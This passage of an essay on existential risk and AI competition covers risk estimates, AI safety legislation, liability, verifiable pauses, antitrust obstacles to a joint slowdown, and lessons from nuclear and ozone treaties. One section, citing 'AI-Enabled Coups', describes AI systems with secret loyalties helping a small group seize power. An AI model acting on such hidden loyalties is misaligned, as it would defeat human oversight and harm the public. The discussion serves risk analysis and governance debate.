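| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
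| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| **All human-made risks, including some not listed** | **1 in 6** |

On these figures, human-made risk is about 1,700 times as large as natural risk. Ord excludes naturally arising pandemics from the natural total, which fits Baum's point that people now do much to spread them.

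A long record of survival supports the total for natural risk, although Ord helped write the paper that analysed that record, so the total is not independent of the paper. The total for human-made risk is mostly judgement, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years and the most worrying AI systems do not exist yet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the risk for 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. But Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year.

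Sceptical forecasters also think human-made risk is larger than natural risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median expert gave 6 percent. A natural risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would add up to only about 0.09 percent by 2100. The conclusion that human-made risk now exceeds natural risk is therefore much more secure than any estimate of the ratio between them.

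A human-made risk need not come from competition. Ord estimates that unforeseen human-made risks are as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as engineered pandemics are, and nobody can know whether competition would cause the unforeseen ones.

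## Ways to end harmful competition, and the dangers of a single power

Rivals who endanger each other will stop if their reasons for doing so disappear. The trap that caught the two companies requires several actors, a private gain, shared harm and no binding agreement, so removing any one of these is enough to end it. Rules and verified agreements bind the actors, liability makes whoever takes a risk pay for the harm, sharing the prize reduces the private gain, and mergers reduce the number of actors. If mergers continued until only one actor remained, that single power would bring dangers of its own.

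### Rules that bind every competitor

Most ice hockey players once played without helmets, although many would have welcomed a rule requiring them. Schelling explained in 1973 that a player who wore a helmet when others didn't might see slightly less well and look timid, while a rule would put no player at a disadvantage. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979.

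No government has the authority over every AI developer that the league had over every player. In the United States, the states have acted first. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will apply similar rules from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster called a first for any state.

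These laws mainly require developers to disclose their precautions, and largely let them decide how many to take. The fines are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than a day's sales and would not outweigh the gain from beating a rival to market.

In September ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding government standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress have put forward since then. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let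 the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. That limit is the closest any of the bills comes to a rule against racing, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and it has only one Republican backer.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. A June draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

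Companies can also weaken the rules meant to bind them. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A perfect American law would still end only the race between American companies, unless China adopted a similar one.

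### Making the risk-taker pay

Liability can work without a regulator who knows which precautions are best. American employers have to insure their workers against injury, and larger firms pay more if they have more accidents. The economists Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that deaths at work would be at least a fifth higher without this system.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. This would give them a reason to prevent moderate accidents, but liability deters less once the damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has. Its own expected loss is therefore $1 billion, so it would take the risk for a gain of $2 billion.

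Courts could not award damages after an extinction, so the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that they impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. This would make developers pay for the larger risk in advance, but only if a smaller accident happens first and a judge can tell how close it came to catastrophe.

### Agreements that rivals can check

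In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each sent inspectors to the other's bases, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Such a treaty needs someone who can enforce it, as well as inspections that can reveal cheating.

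Proposals to pause AI have not yet reached the stage of inspections. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory paused. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the likely reason is that none could be confident the others would follow.

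In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, citing the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. This is a good objection to one country stopping alone, but the statement calling for the ban did not propose that.

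Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. By its account, several laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would start and end a pause, and who would settle disputes.

Computer chips are the most promising thing to inspect, because training a powerful model takes many of them and few companies can make them. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would have governments monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and ban training runs above a fixed size. However, chips can be diverted. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that had allegedly reached China through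 a customer. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly dangerous systems.

### How competition law can prevent restraint

A pause that solved all these problems might still be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering its justification. A joint pause by AI companies is, in form, an agreement to stop making products, so the law could forbid it even if its purpose were safety.

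Felstead doubts that a safety defence would succeed even if a court were willing to hear one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

The legal risk depends on how binding the pause is. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and notify other developers, who would stop work on similar models until the danger was under control. According to Felstead, the companies would run little legal risk if each decided for itself whether to stop, more if each signed a contract with a shared auditor, and the most if they signed an agreement with one another. A plaintiff would use the same commitments and checks that make a pause hold to prove an illegal agreement.

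Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. The case rests largely on the events of 12 September, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). That day, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say this was an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Much of the case may depend on whether a court thinks public statements of support amount to an agreement.

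The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, but in a multipolar trap, a company that does so loses out to its competitors. They also accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lawyer warned against leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements". The warning is reasonable, since companies that agreed to slow down could also use the agreement to keep out new competitors.

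Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also sought a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, and that the Trump administration regards this as an attempt to shut out rivals. President Trump has also rejected regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

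Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. That would also answer the plaintiffs' complaint that private companies were making the decision.

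### Sharing the prize, or having fewer competitors

Until 1995, halibut boats in Alaska raced one another for a limited total catch. As the boats got faster, regulators shortened the season until it lasted only a few days a year, and crews went out in dangerous weather because missing a day meant losing a large part of the season. Regulators then gave each owner a fixed share of the catch. The season grew to about eight months, and rescue missions became much rarer.

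AI companies could share their prize in a similar way. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful, like-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Such promises work best when the prize is money and a court can enforce them. The Alaskan fishers, for example, trust their shares because a government enforces them. If the prize is military supremacy, the winner could keep all of it because nobody would be strong enough to make it share.

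Rivals can also join forces. Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb in 1943, so neither had to fear that the other would finish first. But in 1946 Congress cut off most of the sharing, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. Also in 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place.

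### Whether people coordinate better than their failures suggest

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks histories of the Cold War give too gloomy a picture. They are full of near misses, which can make all these remedies seem hopeless. Shah was replying to *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck 2020), a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about nuclear weapons. Shah mostly endorsed the optimist, who points out that anyone who had bet in 1945 on another nuclear attack within fifty years would have lost.

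No human-made disaster has killed a tenth of humanity. Shah infers that some unknown "filter" makes very bad failures unlikely. The filter may be that people take more care when more is at stake. Shah applies this mainly to accidents, which nearly everyone wants to prevent, and less to wars.

The pessimist, who speaks for Buck, replies that the world may just have been lucky. Someone who thought leaders were reckless might still have given a 30 percent chance that nobody would use the bomb again, so the peaceful outcome would not be very surprising. That person would also have won bets on how recklessly governments would behave, for example on whether one would build a doomsday machine. The peaceful record is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of avoiding one for the 77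 years since then would have been 46 percent. Even at 3 percent a year, it would have been almost 10 percent.

Another commenter, Rafael Harth, objected that people can only look back on a history that left them alive. Lukas Finnveden worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that humanity is equally likely to be competent or less competent at handling dangerous technology:

| | No disaster | 5% of people survive | Extinction |
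|---|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| **Less competent** | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Humanity is seven times as likely to avoid disaster if it is competent, so seeing no disaster raises the probability that it is competent from 50 to 87.5 percent. But on one theory of survivorship, people should compare themselves only with others who would be alive to ask the question. Nearly all of those people live in a world without a disaster whether humanity is competent or not, so the probability rises only to about 52 percent.

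Finnveden thought extinction much less likely than in the table, and Shah replied that most disasters would have left plenty of survivors. If every disaster in the example killed a tenth of humanity and nobody risked extinction, the correction would lower the probability of competence only from 87.5 to 86.8 percent. Survivorship therefore weakens Shah's argument only slightly, but luck remains a serious alternative explanation. Shah put the existential risk from AI at about 10 percent, and guessed that it would be perhaps 30 percent if humanity's record so far were due only to luck.

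### The ozone layer and the bomb

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of global coordination. Governments agreed to cut production of CFCs and other chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. They have since phased out about 99 percent of these chemicals. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. When some factories in eastern China apparently broke the ban in the 2010s, scientists detected the CFCs in the air, and emissions fell again.

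Phasing out CFCs was easier than restraining AI would be. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes, and no country expected CFCs to make it a superpower. The American government also calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. By that estimate, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments disagree far more about the danger of AI than they did about CFCs, and air sampling, which can reveal secret CFC emissions, cannot detect a secret training run.

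Nuclear non-proliferation is a closer parallel to the problem of AI, because nuclear weapons can help a government survive. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. South Africa dismantled the weapons it had made, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

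Bomb fuel is hard to make, which helped inspectors. Advanced chips are similarly scarce, but once a developer has trained a model, anyone who steals it can copy it. A more important difference is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly bound countries without nuclear weapons, and the superpowers went on racing each other. An agreement on superintelligence would have to restrain the front-runners first.

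### What a vulnerable world might need

Treaties like these take years to negotiate, and Bostrom worries that a future technology might not allow that much time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he argues that the world could cope with dangerous inventions in general only by greatly strengthening both policing and global governance.

To stop every dangerous individual, a state might have to watch everyone. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious behaviour and alert an officer, who could call the wearer or send the police. If this cost $140 per person a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than about 1 percent of world economic output.

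Surveillance would be most useful where one person could cause a catastrophe with easily available materials. It would do little to stop two states from racing, and could make their wars worse, since states that control their citizens closely are better at raising armies and taxes. Bostrom's answer to that problem is global governance strong enough to ban a weapon and inspect every country. Protecting against a deadly germ that one person could make might require both surveillance and global governance, since every state would have to monitor its citizens.

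A surveillance system would take years to build and instructions for a weapon could spread in hours, so waiting until the danger is obvious could leave too little time. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who took control. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent groups before anyone could use it.

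Bostrom does not conclude that the world should do any of this. He leaves most of the arguments against surveillance and world government for others to weigh, and "offers no judgment about the overall balance". The case for either is only as strong as the probability of such an invention. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology.

### Permanent tyranny

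The economist Bryan Caplan argued against a single power in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, partly because their successors could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer, richer countries to compare itself with. If medicine could greatly extend a dictator's life, the government might also avoid the problem of succession.

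Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remained. These are guesses, but they show how much of the danger he attributed to the loss of rivals.

AI could remove another limit on tyrants, their need for other people to obey them. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow held all the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases but failed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. An army of machines might obey such an order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power if AI systems were openly loyal to one leader, if they had been given secret loyalties, or if only a few people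 had access to the best ones. A race does not protect against this, because the winner may seize power.

Even a well-meaning world government would have no rivals to learn from when it made a mistake. From 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, and its biologists fell far behind. They could recover in the 1960s because genetics research had continued in other countries. If Lysenko had persuaded a world government, that research might have stopped everywhere. The European Union's antitrust chief also sees competition in AI as a safeguard, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

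### Weighing the two dangers

A lasting tyranny and a war that ends civilisation could both be existential catastrophes, so the value of a remedy for one depends partly on how it affects the other. Suppose that rivalry creates a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe each year, and that a world government would remove this risk but have a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny soon after it formed. Over a century, rivalry would be slightly safer, with a risk of 9.5 percent. Over five centuries, its risk would be 39 percent, and the government would be much safer at 10 percent. But if the government also had a 0.1 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny in each later year, it would never be safer than rivalry.

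Nobody knows any of these numbers, and small changes in them reverse the answer. With such evidence, it is hard to justify either an irreversible step towards one power or confidence that rivals can keep competing safely for centuries.

Many arrangements lie between unrestrained competition and a single world power. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites but has no army, and it reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a response. The agency is so weak that it could never rule the world, but it also could not stop North Korea from building a bomb.
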